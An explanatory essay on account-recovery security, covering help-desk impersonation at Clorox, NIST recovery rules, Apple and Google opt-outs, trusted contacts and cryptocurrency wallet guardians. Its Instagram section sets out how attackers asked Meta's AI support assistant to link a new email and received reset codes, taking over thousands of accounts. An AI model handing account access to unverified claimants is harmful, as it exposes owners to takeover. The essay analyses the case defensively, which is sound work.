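The best-documented case is a lawsuit by Clorox, which makes cleaning products, against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the complaint, which Clorox filed in California in July 2025. Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal phoned the help desk several times, posing as an employee, and that agents did the following without checking who was calling:

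- They reset the employee's password for Okta, a service that signs staff in to their work software.
- They reset the password for Clorox's private network, after the caller claimed not to have that one either.
- They reset the employee's Microsoft second factor twice.
- They reset the Okta credentials again.
- They changed the phone number that received the employee's text-message codes.

Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one agent's reply to the caller: "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

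The intruder used this access to study Clorox's network and pick a second employee, who worked in IT security. In two more calls, the intruder got that person's second factors reset too, and so gained special privileges on the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its damages at $380 million, and has also reported $100 million in insurance payments for the attack.

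From January 2023, Clorox's rules for resets required support agents to check the caller's identity with a tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. They also had to email both the employee and the manager about the reset. Clorox alleges that the agent did none of this. The fallback questions would have been a weak defence, since an impostor can often find a manager's name on a professional networking site. The email to the manager might have been a better one, because it would have reached someone the intruder was not impersonating.

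Cognizant denies responsibility. It says that Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's security. Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit go ahead. The ruling does not decide whose account is right. Even if Clorox proves all its allegations about the calls, a court could still find that Clorox's own weak defences made the damage worse.

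Other companies have faced similar calls. In a joint advisory with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) describe the methods of a criminal group called Scattered Spider. Members of the group pose as employees and persuade help-desk staff to reset a password and move the employee's second factor to a device the group controls. They also pose as IT staff to get one-time codes from employees, so a company that trains only its help desk is still vulnerable.

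The casino company MGM Resorts estimated that a 2023 attack would cut its third-quarter results by roughly $100 million, according to Trusona, which links the attack to help-desk deception. Trusona has a commercial interest in making the threat look large, but the estimate comes from MGM's filing to investors.

In spring 2025, hackers attacked the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods within two weeks. BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging companies to review how their help desks reset passwords. In its advice, which Business Wales' *Incidents impacting retailers* reproduces, the centre particularly stresses staff whose accounts have extra privileges. This advice fits the Clorox case well, where the second employee's account mattered most, though it does not show how the intruders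 got into each retailer.

### Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool

Meta introduced automated support for Facebook and Instagram partly because its existing support was poor. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that support "hasn't always met expectations" and announced a test of an AI support assistant. It also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 percent that year. This was a relative increase, and Meta did not give the starting rate, so the change could have been from 10 to 13 percent or from 60 to 78.

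When Meta (2026) launched the assistant widely in March, it said the assistant could reset passwords and typically answered in under five seconds. Meta was also starting to offer it to people who could not sign in, beginning with some cases in the US and Canada. Meta promised to keep people involved in its riskiest decisions, but the examples it gave were reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts, not password resets.

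At the end of May, videos circulated on the messaging service Telegram showing how to take over an Instagram account with the assistant's help. Krebs on Security (2026) describes the steps. The attacker first used a VPN, which can disguise a user's location, to appear to be near the owner's home. The attacker then asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which let the attacker set a new password.

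The intruders posted pro-Iranian messages on the dormant Obama White House account and on the account of a senior US Space Force official. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and claimed that these were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

Meta says it discovered the problem on 31 May. Its filing in the state of Maine dates the incident to 17 April, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*. Attackers may therefore have been using the flaw for more than six weeks. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages suggesting that the flaw was several months old. It is also unclear when the attacks ended, because The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that they seemed to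 continue after Meta announced a fix.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Many press accounts say hackers talked a chatbot into misbehaving. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*, from this week in security, says hackers "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a security researcher at Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to persuasion.

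Meta gave state regulators a different explanation. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a company lawyer wrote that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The lawyer blamed a separate piece of code, which should have compared the address the claimant typed with the one on the account. It didn't, so the system sent a reset link to the claimant's address instead of rejecting the request.

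The attackers' messages support Meta on this point. In a video described by 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram*, the attacker's message began "Just link my new email address", gave the username and the address, and ended with a thank-you. It used no cover story or clever wording. Willison (2026), a software developer, remarked that this barely counted as an attack on the AI model. A web form missing the same check would also have sent the link.

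Meta's explanation is still a narrow defence, because the company let an assistant start a password reset for a stranger, using an address the stranger supplied, and relied on a single check to make this safe. Willison criticised Meta for giving the assistant the power to skip the entire recovery process. Meta also had a commercial reason to defend the assistant, since it was promoting a similar product to businesses that month.

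The explanation affects the repair. Training the assistant to be more suspicious might have stopped some attackers, but others would have reworded the request until it worked. If the code had checked the address, it would not have mattered whether attackers persuaded the assistant.

### How many accounts the attackers took

Meta told Maine's attorney general that 20,225 people were potentially affected, including 30 in Maine. It reported 37 to Nebraska's attorney general. Meta counted a user only if somebody had reset the password through the tool, the account had no second factor, and an outsider had probably signed in. It calls the count an upper bound because some of the people who signed in may have been the accounts' owners.

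The tool was for people who were locked out, and some of them must have lost access to their old email address. In Meta's records, an owner who entered a new address and received a link would look much like an attacker. The missing check let impostors in, but it may also have let in some owners whom a working check would have refused.

*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives higher figures from internal Meta documents. Roughly 34,000 accounts were affected. Attackers breached about 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. For the other 14,000, a second factor may have blocked the sign-in after someone reset the password, though the article does not explain the gap. The username changes are the strongest evidence of real takeovers, since few owners would rename their account just after recovering it.

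The hackers said the method failed on accounts that had two-factor authentication switched on, according to Krebs on Security, and Meta wrote the same in its letter. Tangermann wrote in another early report that changing the email address let the hackers complete two-factor authentication. The confusion may come from the emailed code, which looks like a second factor but was only part of the reset.

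Even a code sent by text message would therefore probably have saved these accounts. But a second factor protects against support resets only if support can't remove it on request, and at Clorox the support agents reset the second factor as well.

Meta switched off the tool on the day it found the problem and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It made everyone with a potentially affected account pass a security check before getting back in. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other services. Isaac and Tan report that, according to the internal documents, Meta otherwise paused only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left all its other products on.

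An error in an automated tool can spread much further than one made by a single help desk agent. The Clorox intruder had to phone the help desk again for most of the resets. At Instagram, anyone who saw the video could repeat the method. The total averages about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days, though most of the attacks may have come near the end.

### What NIST requires

NIST's current rules on sign-in and recovery (SP 800-63B-4, one volume of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*) would not allow either kind of reset. The rules bind US federal agencies, but companies such as Meta can choose whether to follow them.

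The rules accept four kinds of evidence for recovery. The claimant can give a code saved when the account was set up, a code the provider sends to an address or phone number it has already validated, or a code received through a recovery contact. The claimant can also repeat identity proofing, in which the provider checks documents or similar evidence of who the person is.

The amount of evidence depends on how strongly the account was protected. If a password alone was enough to sign in, one code is enough to recover. If the account required two factors, the claimant needs one of the following:

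- two codes obtained by different methods
- one code, plus an authenticator that still works
- repeated identity proofing

A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits, too many to guess, and a code the provider sends must have at least six digits. Codes sent by text message or phone call expire after 10 minutes, and emailed ones after 24 hours.

Under these rules, callers cannot prove their identity by sounding confident or knowing a manager's name. Clorox's agents would have had to complete one of the three stronger checks before resetting the caller's password and second factor. At Instagram, a single code would have been enough for an account without a second factor, but Meta would have had to send it to an address it had already validated.

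NIST's rules set no minimum wait, so a provider can follow them and still hand over an account within seconds, with the required notice arriving at the same moment. The rules also leave some owners with no way to recover their accounts. A social network that never checked a user's identity at sign-up has nothing to compare a passport with later, unless the user posted under a real name and photograph.

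### Testing the remedies

A common remedy is for the support agent to hang up and call the number on file. This would probably have stopped the first Clorox call, because the real employee would have answered and known nothing about it. It would have helped less by the end of that day, after the agent had changed the number for text-message codes. The agent should therefore call a number that was on the account well before the claim, for the same reason that Google may keep offering an old number for seven days. Calling back doesn't help an owner who has lost the phone, and a thief who has stolen it can answer the call.

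A second approver works well if that person knows the claimant. A manager who gets a request to approve a reset can check with the employee in person or by video call. Most consumer accounts have no manager. Even among business services, Amft and colleagues found two that sent the approval request to the same mailbox as the claim. A second support agent would catch a colleague who had skipped a step, but would have no better evidence about who the claimant was. Having a second AI model review the first one's decision has the same limitation.

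Sending a notice to the old address takes little effort, but software should send it automatically instead of leaving it to the support agent. Clorox's rules required two emails, and the agent allegedly sent neither. Without a delay, a notice also comes too late to prevent a takeover. In Google's records, half of the owners of hijacked accounts took more than 13 hours to start recovery, while Meta's assistant could answer a request in five seconds.

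Adding a delay to support resets removes the advantage of calling support to avoid the hold. It might also have exposed the Instagram flaw sooner. If Meta had sent notices to the old addresses and then waited 48 hours, owners could have begun complaining in April about resets they hadn't requested, before they lost their accounts. The delay has to cover changes to phone numbers and second factors as well as passwords. Otherwise an impostor can ask support to replace the phone number, then use automated recovery to get a code.

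Delaying resets is expensive at a workplace because an employee without a password may be unable to work. Suppose a company handles 10,000 resets a year and each lost day costs $400. Delaying every reset by a day would cost $4 million a year. To justify that, the delay would need to prevent an intrusion as costly as Clorox's about once every 95 years. If 200 of the resets involve accounts with special privileges, delaying only those would cost $80,000 a year. That could have held up the resets for the Clorox employee in IT security, which gave the intruder privileged access, though it would not have stopped the first calls.

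The most reliable remedy is to limit what the support agent can do. At Clorox, agents were required to verify callers, but they could evidently reset a password without doing so. The software could instead have locked the reset function until MyID confirmed the employee's identity. Then even an agent who believed the caller could not have reset the password.

The same approach suits an AI assistant even better, because nobody can predict every message it will receive. Meta plans to compare the claimant's address with the one on the account. In a stricter design, the assistant could only ask the recovery system to send a link for a particular account, and the system would look up the address itself. If a programmer later broke the comparison, or an attacker found a persuasive new story, the link would still go to the owner's address. This doesn't protect an owner whose mailbox an intruder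 controls, so requests that look risky would still need a delay or a second kind of evidence.

### The cost to locked-out owners

One objection is that all these rules make lockouts longer, and that support exists for people who can't pass the normal checks. A link sent to an owner's old email address is useless if that address no longer works. Before the assistant was introduced, getting back into a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. Some victims of the 2026 attack told 404 Media that they could not reach a human.

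This is a good argument against relying only on addresses already on file, but a weaker one against delay, since someone locked out for three weeks would gladly accept a reset that takes effect in two days. Meta's five-second answers are valuable for people who can still receive a code at their old address or number, and the delay need not apply to them.

People who have lost every contact method on file need a separate, slower route that uses different evidence. Meta's recovery process already includes an optional selfie video, which could help someone whose account has many photos of their face. It would not help much with the account of a shop or a former president's office, where several employees may have had the password and none of them appears in the photos. For those accounts, staff would have to check company records or speak to someone at the organisation, which takes longer and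 costs more. Meta could afford to do that for the Obama White House, but it is less clear that it would for a small bakery, which may depend on Instagram for most of its orders.

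## Giving up recovery by the provider

An account owner who doubts that a provider will turn impostors away can remove the provider's ability to restore access on its own. If nobody at Apple can return an account without a secret that only the owner holds, an impostor cannot talk the staff into handing it over, but an owner who has lost the secret cannot get it back either.

Apple and Google offer three settings that move in this direction, but they go to very different lengths.

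| | Apple's recovery key | Apple's Advanced Data Protection | Google's Advanced Protection Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the owner gives up | Apple's account recovery process | Apple's ability to read most of the stored data | Sign-in without a passkey or security key, and some outside apps |
| What still works | A trusted device, or the key plus a code sent to the trusted phone number | A device passcode, recovery contact or recovery key | A spare passkey or security key, or recovery by Google with extra checks |
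| How long it takes | No published wait | No published wait | "A few days" if Google has to check |
| What happens if the owner has no keys left | Permanent lockout, unless a trusted device remains | Permanent loss of the encrypted data, unless another method remains | Google may still return the account |

### What each setting changes

Apple's recovery key is a 28-character code. Once it is set up, an owner without a trusted device needs both the key and the trusted phone number, so losing either one can lock the owner out. Apple advises people to write the key down and keep copies in more than one place. They should not store it in Apple's password or notes apps, because they could not open those apps during a lockout.

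According to Apple's instructions, an owner who is still signed in can replace the key, or remove it and return to the ordinary process. But in *Lost my recovery key no turn off old one* (2025), a user who had the password and every trusted device reported that Apple kept asking for the old key before it would create a new one. One forum post does not establish that Apple always requires the old key. If it does, the requirement would stop a thief from replacing the key, but it would also stop an owner who noticed in time that the key was missing.

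Advanced Data Protection end-to-end encrypts most of what a user stores in iCloud, including backups, photos and notes. Apple's *How to turn on Advanced Data Protection for iCloud* explains that the company no longer has the encryption keys once the feature is on. Before turning it on, the user must set up a recovery key or a recovery contact. Someone who chose only a contact can still use Apple's ordinary recovery process, but it would not restore the encrypted data.

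If a user has set up only a recovery key, Apple refuses to help as a matter of policy. It still holds the encryption keys to much of the data, and could return the files if it changed the policy or a court ordered it to. If the user has also turned on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can't return those files even under a court order, because it doesn't hold the keys to them.

Google's Advanced Protection Program is much less final, because members can still ask Google to recover their accounts. Google recommends the program for journalists, activists, political campaign staff and others whom attackers may target. Members need a passkey or a hardware security key to sign in on a new device. A member who has lost every key requests recovery and waits for an email to the recovery address, according to Google's *Common questions with Advanced Protection Program*. After signing in, the member has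 to turn the protection on again.

Google says it takes extra steps to verify anyone who tries to recover such an account, but it doesn't say what those steps are. The published time is also no longer than for many ordinary accounts. Google's *Fix common issues with 2-Step Verification* estimates 3 to 5 business days for people who have lost their second step. Members are therefore trusting Google to be stricter, but they can't check how much stricter it is.

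The protection also has a gap on iPhones. An iCloud backup includes the user's Google sign-in, so an intruder who gets into the Apple account may be able to enter the Google account by restoring the backup. Google advises members to put security keys on their iCloud accounts as well.

### Whether people keep their codes

Giving up recovery by the provider makes sense only for people who can keep a code for years and find it when they need it. *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues, 2024) examined how well users of Tuta, an encrypted email service, manage this. Tuta cannot read its users' mail or reset their passwords. At sign-up it gives each user a 64-character code, which is the only way back in if they forget their password.

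The researchers put a survey in Tuta's newsletter in November 2022, and 281 users completed it. Asked what they would do if they lost their password, only half mentioned the recovery code without prompting. When the survey named the code, 229 said they knew what it was for. These 229 then described where they kept it:

- 78 had put it in a password manager.
- 57 had it on paper, either printed or handwritten.
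- 57 had saved it in a file, on another device or in online storage.
- 35 gave only a vague answer, such as "a safe place".
- 7 had not written it down or could not remember.

Some people gave more than one answer, but only 34 of the 229 had a second copy or used more than one method. The most popular choice was to keep the code in a password manager, but if the manager also holds the password, an owner who can't open it loses both.

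In these figures, nearly everyone who knew about the code had kept it, but the sample was very favourable because the participants had chosen a privacy-focused service, read its newsletter and could still open their mailboxes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues treat the awareness figures as an upper limit. To include people who had lost access, they also analysed 196 threads about recovery on Tuta's Reddit forum. In 48 threads the user had lost the code, and in 37 of those the user had also lost the password.

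Few of these people explained what had happened to the code. Those who did mostly blamed a broken hard drive or a factory reset. Some had never saved it, because they were sure they would not forget the password or thought a written copy would help an intruder. Two did not know the code existed.

In 31 threads, the user had kept a code but it didn't work. One of these users eventually found that they had confused a "1" with an "I". Apple reduces this risk by making users enter the recovery key once during setup, though this doesn't help if their copy later fades or goes missing. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest asking users to test the code from time to time, as the messaging app Signal does with its PIN.

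Many users also did not understand what they were giving up. Of the 229 who knew about the code, 29 believed that Tuta's support staff could help someone who had lost both the code and the password, and another 51 were unsure. So even among unusually careful users, about a third might have expected help that Tuta could not provide.

### When a thief sets the key

If an account can be recovered only with a key, an intruder who sets that key shuts out the owner. Michael Mathews, an executive from Minnesota, alleges that this happened to him. The court order in FindLaw's *Michael Matthews v. Apple, Inc* (the case title misspells his name) recounts his allegation that pickpockets took his iPhone in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 23 December 2023 and locked him out of his Apple accounts within minutes. His complaint says that anyone with an iPhone and its passcode could create a recovery key or replace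 an existing one. Local News Matters reported that Mathews presumes the thieves had watched him type the passcode.

Mathews says he gave Apple proof of his identity, but Apple would not restore his access. Kutak Rock (2025), the law firm that represents him, says Apple cited its recovery-key policy while 2 terabytes of his data remained on its servers. His consulting business has since closed. He wants the data back and at least $5 million in damages.

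The judge assumed that the thieves changed the key, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to treat the complaint as true. No court has yet found that they did. It is also unclear from the order whether Mathews had ever set up a key himself. If he hadn't, it was the thieves who chose to give up recovery by Apple.

AppleInsider described the recovery key as a feature of Advanced Data Protection, but Apple offers the key separately, and the order doesn't mention Advanced Data Protection. If that setting was off, Apple can probably still read Mathews's files and return them. If it was on, a court could award him money but could not make Apple decrypt the files.

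On 20 December 2024, Judge Jon Tigar let five of the claims go ahead, including conversion (wrongfully keeping someone's property) and civil theft. Apple had argued that the thieves caused the harm, but Tigar replied that Mathews was complaining about Apple's later refusal to return the data. He dismissed the privacy claim and several others, but allowed Mathews to revise them. He also declined to consider Apple's terms of service at that stage, so Apple may still be able to argue that users agreed not to hold it liable.

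In the latest reported ruling, from June 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a user's claim that flaws in Apple's recovery-key process had helped hackers get in (Mealey's, *Emotional Distress Claim Over Hacked Apple Account Again Survives Dismissal*, 2025). The report does not name the user, but it appears to be Mathews, because the facts match his case and Tigar had invited him to add detail to his emotional-distress claim. The ruling did not decide whether Apple did anything wrong.

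A victory for Mathews could weaken the recovery key for people who chose it deliberately. If Apple had to accept other proof of identity, impostors could offer it too. But Apple's records should show when each key was created. Apple could keep refusing exceptions for a two-year-old key, but agree to review one created within minutes of a reported theft.

### Delaying a new key

Apple already delays some changes to the recovery key. When the phone is away from familiar locations, Stolen Device Protection requires a one-hour wait and two face or fingerprint checks to add or remove a key, just as it does to change the password.

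Apple released the feature in an iPhone update six days after Mathews sued. His lawyers call the update an attempt to address the flaw in Kutak Rock's *Partner Jon Breyer Represents Client in Suit Against Apple* (2024). The lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted the feature, because it dates from 2023 and responded to earlier reports of thieves spying on passcodes, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026). Users had to turn it on themselves until Apple made it the default in 2026.

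The face or fingerprint check provides most of the protection, since a pickpocket can't pass it however short the wait is. The hour's wait matters if the thief can get past the first check, for instance by staying near a drugged victim, which Six Colors says has happened but appears to be rare. The wait also gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost from another device. Apple (2025) requires only the account password for this, so it helps that the thief can't change the password during the hour.

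Even this short delay is a nuisance for real owners. University System of New Hampshire's *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that people may have to wait an hour during routine troubleshooting. The delay also doesn't normally apply at home, so a partner or housemate who knows the passcode may still be able to change the key there.

A longer delay could cover those cases without holding up anything else if Apple issued the new key immediately but kept the old recovery methods open for a week. A person who then kept the key for three years would lack its full protection for 7 of 1,095 days, or 0.6 percent of the time. The week would be especially useful after a theft, because the owner of a stolen phone usually finds out within hours, without needing to see a notice.

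Keeping the old process open would not have been enough for Mathews, because the thieves could have cancelled his claim just by using his phone. Apple would also have to ignore activity from the device that created the key during that week. If the thieves had also changed the trusted phone number, the old number would have to keep working.

Some owners would be worse off, such as someone who sets up a key because an attack is already under way and would remain exposed to the old weaknesses for the week. An owner who replaces a key because a burglar may have copied it also wants the old one to stop working at once, though the danger in that case is smaller if Apple still requires a code from the trusted phone along with the old key.

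The delay is more awkward with encryption, because Apple would have to keep its copies of the encryption keys for a week after someone turned on Advanced Data Protection so that its old recovery process still worked. People who want their files out of Apple's reach would have to wait, though Apple already makes some users wait before they can turn the setting on. For most others, a week's delay on the recovery key would be a small inconvenience and would remove much of what a thief gains by changing the key.

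### Who gains from opting out

Opting out can make sense for people who have far more to fear from a takeover than from losing the account, but it also depends on how much opting out changes each risk. Suppose a targeted person has a 2 percent chance each year of a takeover through the recovery process. A recovery key cuts this to 0.2 percent but raises the chance of permanent lockout from 0.1 to 1 percent. Among 1,000 targeted people, the key prevents 18 takeovers and causes 9 lockouts each year, so it is worth using if a takeover is more than half as bad as a lockout.

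For someone whose chance of a takeover is 0.1 percent, the same key would prevent about one takeover per 1,000 people and still cause 9 lockouts. A takeover would have to be ten times as bad as a lockout for the key to be worth using. These figures are invented, but they show why advice that suits a dissident can be wrong for someone who is unlikely to be targeted.

A journalist with confidential sources is close to the ideal candidate for giving up recovery. An intruder who reads the mailbox could expose people who never agreed to the risk, and no rollback can undo that, while losing old messages would mostly hurt the journalist. But turning off recovery would not have stopped the hired hackers who targeted Gmail accounts, because they used fake sign-in pages. Google's program addresses that attack directly, and a journalist who keeps a spare security key at the newsroom should rarely need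 its slower recovery process. Someone facing a government that can produce convincing identity documents might still prefer a service that can't return the account to anyone.

A family with a photo archive is usually better off keeping recovery by the provider, because few strangers want the photos and the family can't replace them. A recovery key is one more thing to lose, and the Tuta study suggests that many people would keep only one copy. If the family also has the photos on a drive at home, a lockout does much less harm and the choice matters less. The family has a better reason to opt out if a hostile former partner knows everyone's birthdays and old passwords. In that case a trusted relative should hold a copy of the key, or the archive could be lost if the only person who has it dies.

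A small business can suffer badly from either error. An intruder in the mailbox can send customers false invoices, and a lockout can stop work, as Mathews says it did at his firm. A business with several employees can avoid relying on one person's key by using accounts managed by an administrator, who, unlike Google, knows the staff. Google lets these accounts join its Advanced Protection Program if the administrator allows it. A sole trader has no administrator to turn to, and should keep copies of the business's records outside the account before giving up the provider's help.

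## Trusted contacts, guardians and time-locked wallets

An owner who doubts a provider's judgement but might lose a recovery key can instead name trusted people in advance. One or more of them later confirm that the person asking for access is the owner. A friend who knows the owner's voice has evidence that Apple and Google lack. But an impostor can trick or pressure that friend, and some friends are dishonest, so several of these systems also include a waiting period.

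### Recovery contacts at Apple and Google

Apple lets an owner name up to five recovery contacts, each of whom needs an Apple device. Members of the owner's Family Sharing group become contacts as soon as the owner picks them, while anyone else has to accept an invitation. An owner who is locked out then takes these steps:

1. Start account recovery and verify some information.
2. Reach the contact in person or by phone.
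3. Get a six-digit code from the contact.
4. Enter the code and choose a new password.

The contact never gets access to the account, but can help the owner restore data encrypted under Advanced Data Protection. Apple does not know who the owner's contacts are, so it can't remind an owner who has forgotten them.

Google lets an account owner add up to ten recovery contacts, according to Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts*. A contact has 7 days to accept the invitation, and the owner must then wait 7 days before using that contact. Someone who is already locked out cannot add a contact. When the owner needs help, Google shows a number that the owner must pass to the contact within 15 minutes. The contact's device shows three numbers, and the contact picks the matching one. A contact who guesses would be right a third of the time, so the check depends on the contact talking to the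 owner.

Even with a contact's help, Google may impose a security hold if it wants more proof. Google does not let members of its Advanced Protection Program have recovery contacts. It gives no reason, but it may consider recovery contacts too weak for people whom attackers target.

The 7-day delay on new contacts guards against an intruder who is already signed in and adds an accomplice as a contact. When the accomplice accepts, Google emails both the account's address and the recovery address. The intruder can delete the email in the account's inbox but may not have access to the recovery address. Apple's setup instructions do not mention a similar delay.

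By contrast, according to Google's *Set up recovery options*, Google disables a recovery method if it suspects that someone else added it, and deletes it unless the owner confirms it within 30 days. An inattentive owner loses a way back in, but an intruder gains nothing from the owner's silence.

### Testing friends with false requests

Schechter, Egelman and Reeder built a system for recovering Microsoft's Windows Live accounts through contacts and tested it in *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know* (2009). The account owner named four contacts, called trustees, and needed codes from three of them. To get a code, a trustee had to follow a link in an email, explain the request and sign a pledge. Once one trustee had a code, the system emailed the others and suggested that they call the owner.

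The researchers first tested whether owners could get back into their accounts. They invited 43 Hotmail users who had named trustees several months earlier, and offered prizes for speed. Thirty opened the instructions, and 19 tried to reach their trustees. Seventeen of them got all three codes, and 12 did so within a day.

Recovery succeeded for 89 percent of those who tried it, but for only 57 percent of those who opened the instructions. Some who gave up might have tried harder if they had really lost their mailbox. Memory was a bigger problem, since 13 of the 18 people who got at least two codes needed the system to tell them who their trustees were. One participant asked for the third code by text message and didn't get it. Her trustees were right to refuse, because the system had told them not to trust text messages, which are easy to forge.

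Next, the researchers tested impersonation by email. They sent trustees requests for codes from new addresses in the owners' names, using messages drafted with the security researcher Dan Kaminsky. Of the 89 trustees whose response they could establish or infer, 4 gave up a code, 52 raised the matter with the owner, and 33 apparently did nothing. At those rates, an impostor who knew who all four trustees were would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting three codes before anyone warned the owner.

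Phone calls from people close to the owner succeeded far more often. The callers were mostly spouses or friends of at least five years, and they got the code in 19 of 42 calls, or 45 percent. If every call had that chance of success and nobody warned the owner, a caller who tried all four trustees would get at least three codes 24 percent of the time. If two codes were enough, the caller would succeed 61 percent of the time.

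Schechter and colleagues regard the 45 percent as an upper limit, partly because the callers knew the owners so well. Also, nobody had told the trustees about their role, and people who have agreed to it might be more careful. Still, Kim, Tang and Anderson, in *Social Authentication*, found the same weakness in tests that ask users to recognise their friends in photos, which work much less well against people in the owner's circle.

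### Guardians in cryptocurrency wallets

Apple and Google decide how much weight to give a trusted contact's confirmation when someone tries to recover an account. A smart-contract wallet is a cryptocurrency account whose rules, including those for recovery, run as a public program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. The owner normally makes payments with a private key stored on a phone or another device, and names guardians who can replace the key if the owner loses it. A guardian can be a friend's wallet, the owner's spare device or a company.

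In an example from the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, an owner with five guardians loses a phone and needs three of them to approve a new key. Two friends sign the request, and the owner signs with a hardware wallet (a small device that stores keys) that serves as the third guardian. The code then enforces a 48-hour delay, or time lock, during which anyone with the old key can cancel. Nobody does, so the new phone's key replaces the old one, and the money stays in the account throughout.

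Requiring more guardians makes the account harder to steal but easier for the owner to lose. Suppose each guardian is reachable 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The owner can reach at least three of five 94 percent of the time, but all five only 33 percent of the time. If two guardians have lost their own keys without telling anyone, an owner who needs three approvals must reach all three of the others, and the chance drops to 51 percent. The Ethereum Foundation warns that nothing on the blockchain shows when a guardian has lost their keys.

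Time locks vary widely in length. The Ethereum Foundation gives 36 hours for the Argent wallet, while Becerra Sanchez and colleagues give 48, citing Argent's support pages. Candide's *Account Recovery* describes an add-on for other wallets. The add-on waits 3 days by default according to Candide's *SocialRecoveryModule SDK Reference*, but 14 according to the Ethereum Foundation. Safe, a wallet that can require several people to sign each payment, suggests 28 days.

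| | Who can approve a new key | Time lock | Who can cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argent | At least half the guardians | 36 or 48 hours | A majority of the owner and guardians (with one guardian, either alone) |
| Candide | As many guardians as the owner chooses, typically 2 of 3 | 3 or 14 days by default | The owner alone |
| Safe | A "recoverer", which can be one person or a group | 28 days by default, with 7, 14 and 56 also on offer | As many signers as a payment requires |

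### When two guardians collude

Suppose two guardians agree to steal the money. If the wallet requires three of five guardians, they need a third. Under Candide's typical two-of-three rule, they can start a recovery by themselves, and the owner has until the time lock ends to cancel it with the old key. In the current version, removing a guardian also cancels the recovery. An owner who misses the deadline will probably lose everything, because nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment.

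An Argent wallet owner is in a weaker position. With three guardians, two can approve a recovery, and the owner needs the third guardian's help to cancel it. With two guardians, one can approve a recovery, and the owner needs the other's help to cancel it, so the owner cannot stop them if they are working together.

Argent's rule works better than Candide's against a thief who has the owner's key. If the key alone were enough to cancel a recovery, the thief could block the owner's attempt, just as an intruder can at Apple or Google. Argent warns that this could happen to an owner with only one guardian. Candide's rule works better against dishonest guardians.

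Guardians may also want to keep an owner out without taking the money. Zellic's *Guardians could prevent account recovery* describes a flaw that allowed this in an early version of a recovery program by the company Biconomy. Guardians could keep the owner waiting indefinitely by repeatedly replacing the pending request with a new one. Biconomy changed the code to reject new requests while one was pending, but a false request filed first may then delay a genuine one.

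Honest guardians can also start separate recoveries of the same account. Docs.rs' *Crate pallet_recovery* documents a program for Polkadot blockchains that lets an account's owner rank groups of guardians and give each group its own delay. In its example, the owner's family ranks first with a 10-day delay, and friends rank second with a 20-day delay. If the friends start a recovery on day 6 and the family starts one on day 15, the family gets control on day 25, a day before the friends would have.

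If the friends had started two days earlier, they would have gained control first, and the family could then have taken it from them. The ranking determines who ends up with the account, but by then the friends could have spent any money that was free to move.

### Whether the owner is watching

Safe's app sends no notice when someone starts a recovery, so the owner has to open the app to find out. An owner who opens it about once a week, at random times, has a 35 percent chance of seeing the recovery within 3 days and a 98 percent chance within 28 days. For an owner who opens it about once a month, the chances are 10 and 61 percent.

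Safe's long delay partly makes up for the missing notice, but a genuine owner without a spare key has to wait four weeks for their money. Candide gives developers instructions for adding alerts, and an older post by Argent says that the owner gets a notice and 36 hours to cancel. ConsenSys Diligence's *Argent Account & Multisig for StarkNet* (2023), an audit of a later Argent wallet with a one-week delay, warns that owners have to monitor the wallet and act quickly if an attacker gains control of a guardian.

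### KELP and abandoned addresses

An owner who never named a guardian has nobody to approve a new key. *Reactive key-loss protection in blockchains* proposes a protocol called KELP for this situation. Anyone can claim any blockchain address that allows it, without evidence, but has to put down a deposit that they lose if the owner still has the key. A claim has three stages:

1. **Commit.** The claimant publishes a hash of the claim and pays a first deposit. A hash is a short code calculated from some data. Nobody can work backwards from it, but anyone who later sees the data can check that the two match.
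2. **Reveal.** Within a few hours or days, the claimant publishes the claim itself and pays a second deposit. The program checks the claim against the hash and credits both deposits to the claimed address.
3. **Claim or challenge.** If nobody challenges the claim for a set period, which could be months or even years, the claimant takes control of the address and gets the deposits back with it. If the owner challenges by signing with the key, the claim fails and the owner keeps the deposits.

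The hash covers three items:

hash(claimed address, receiving address, random number)

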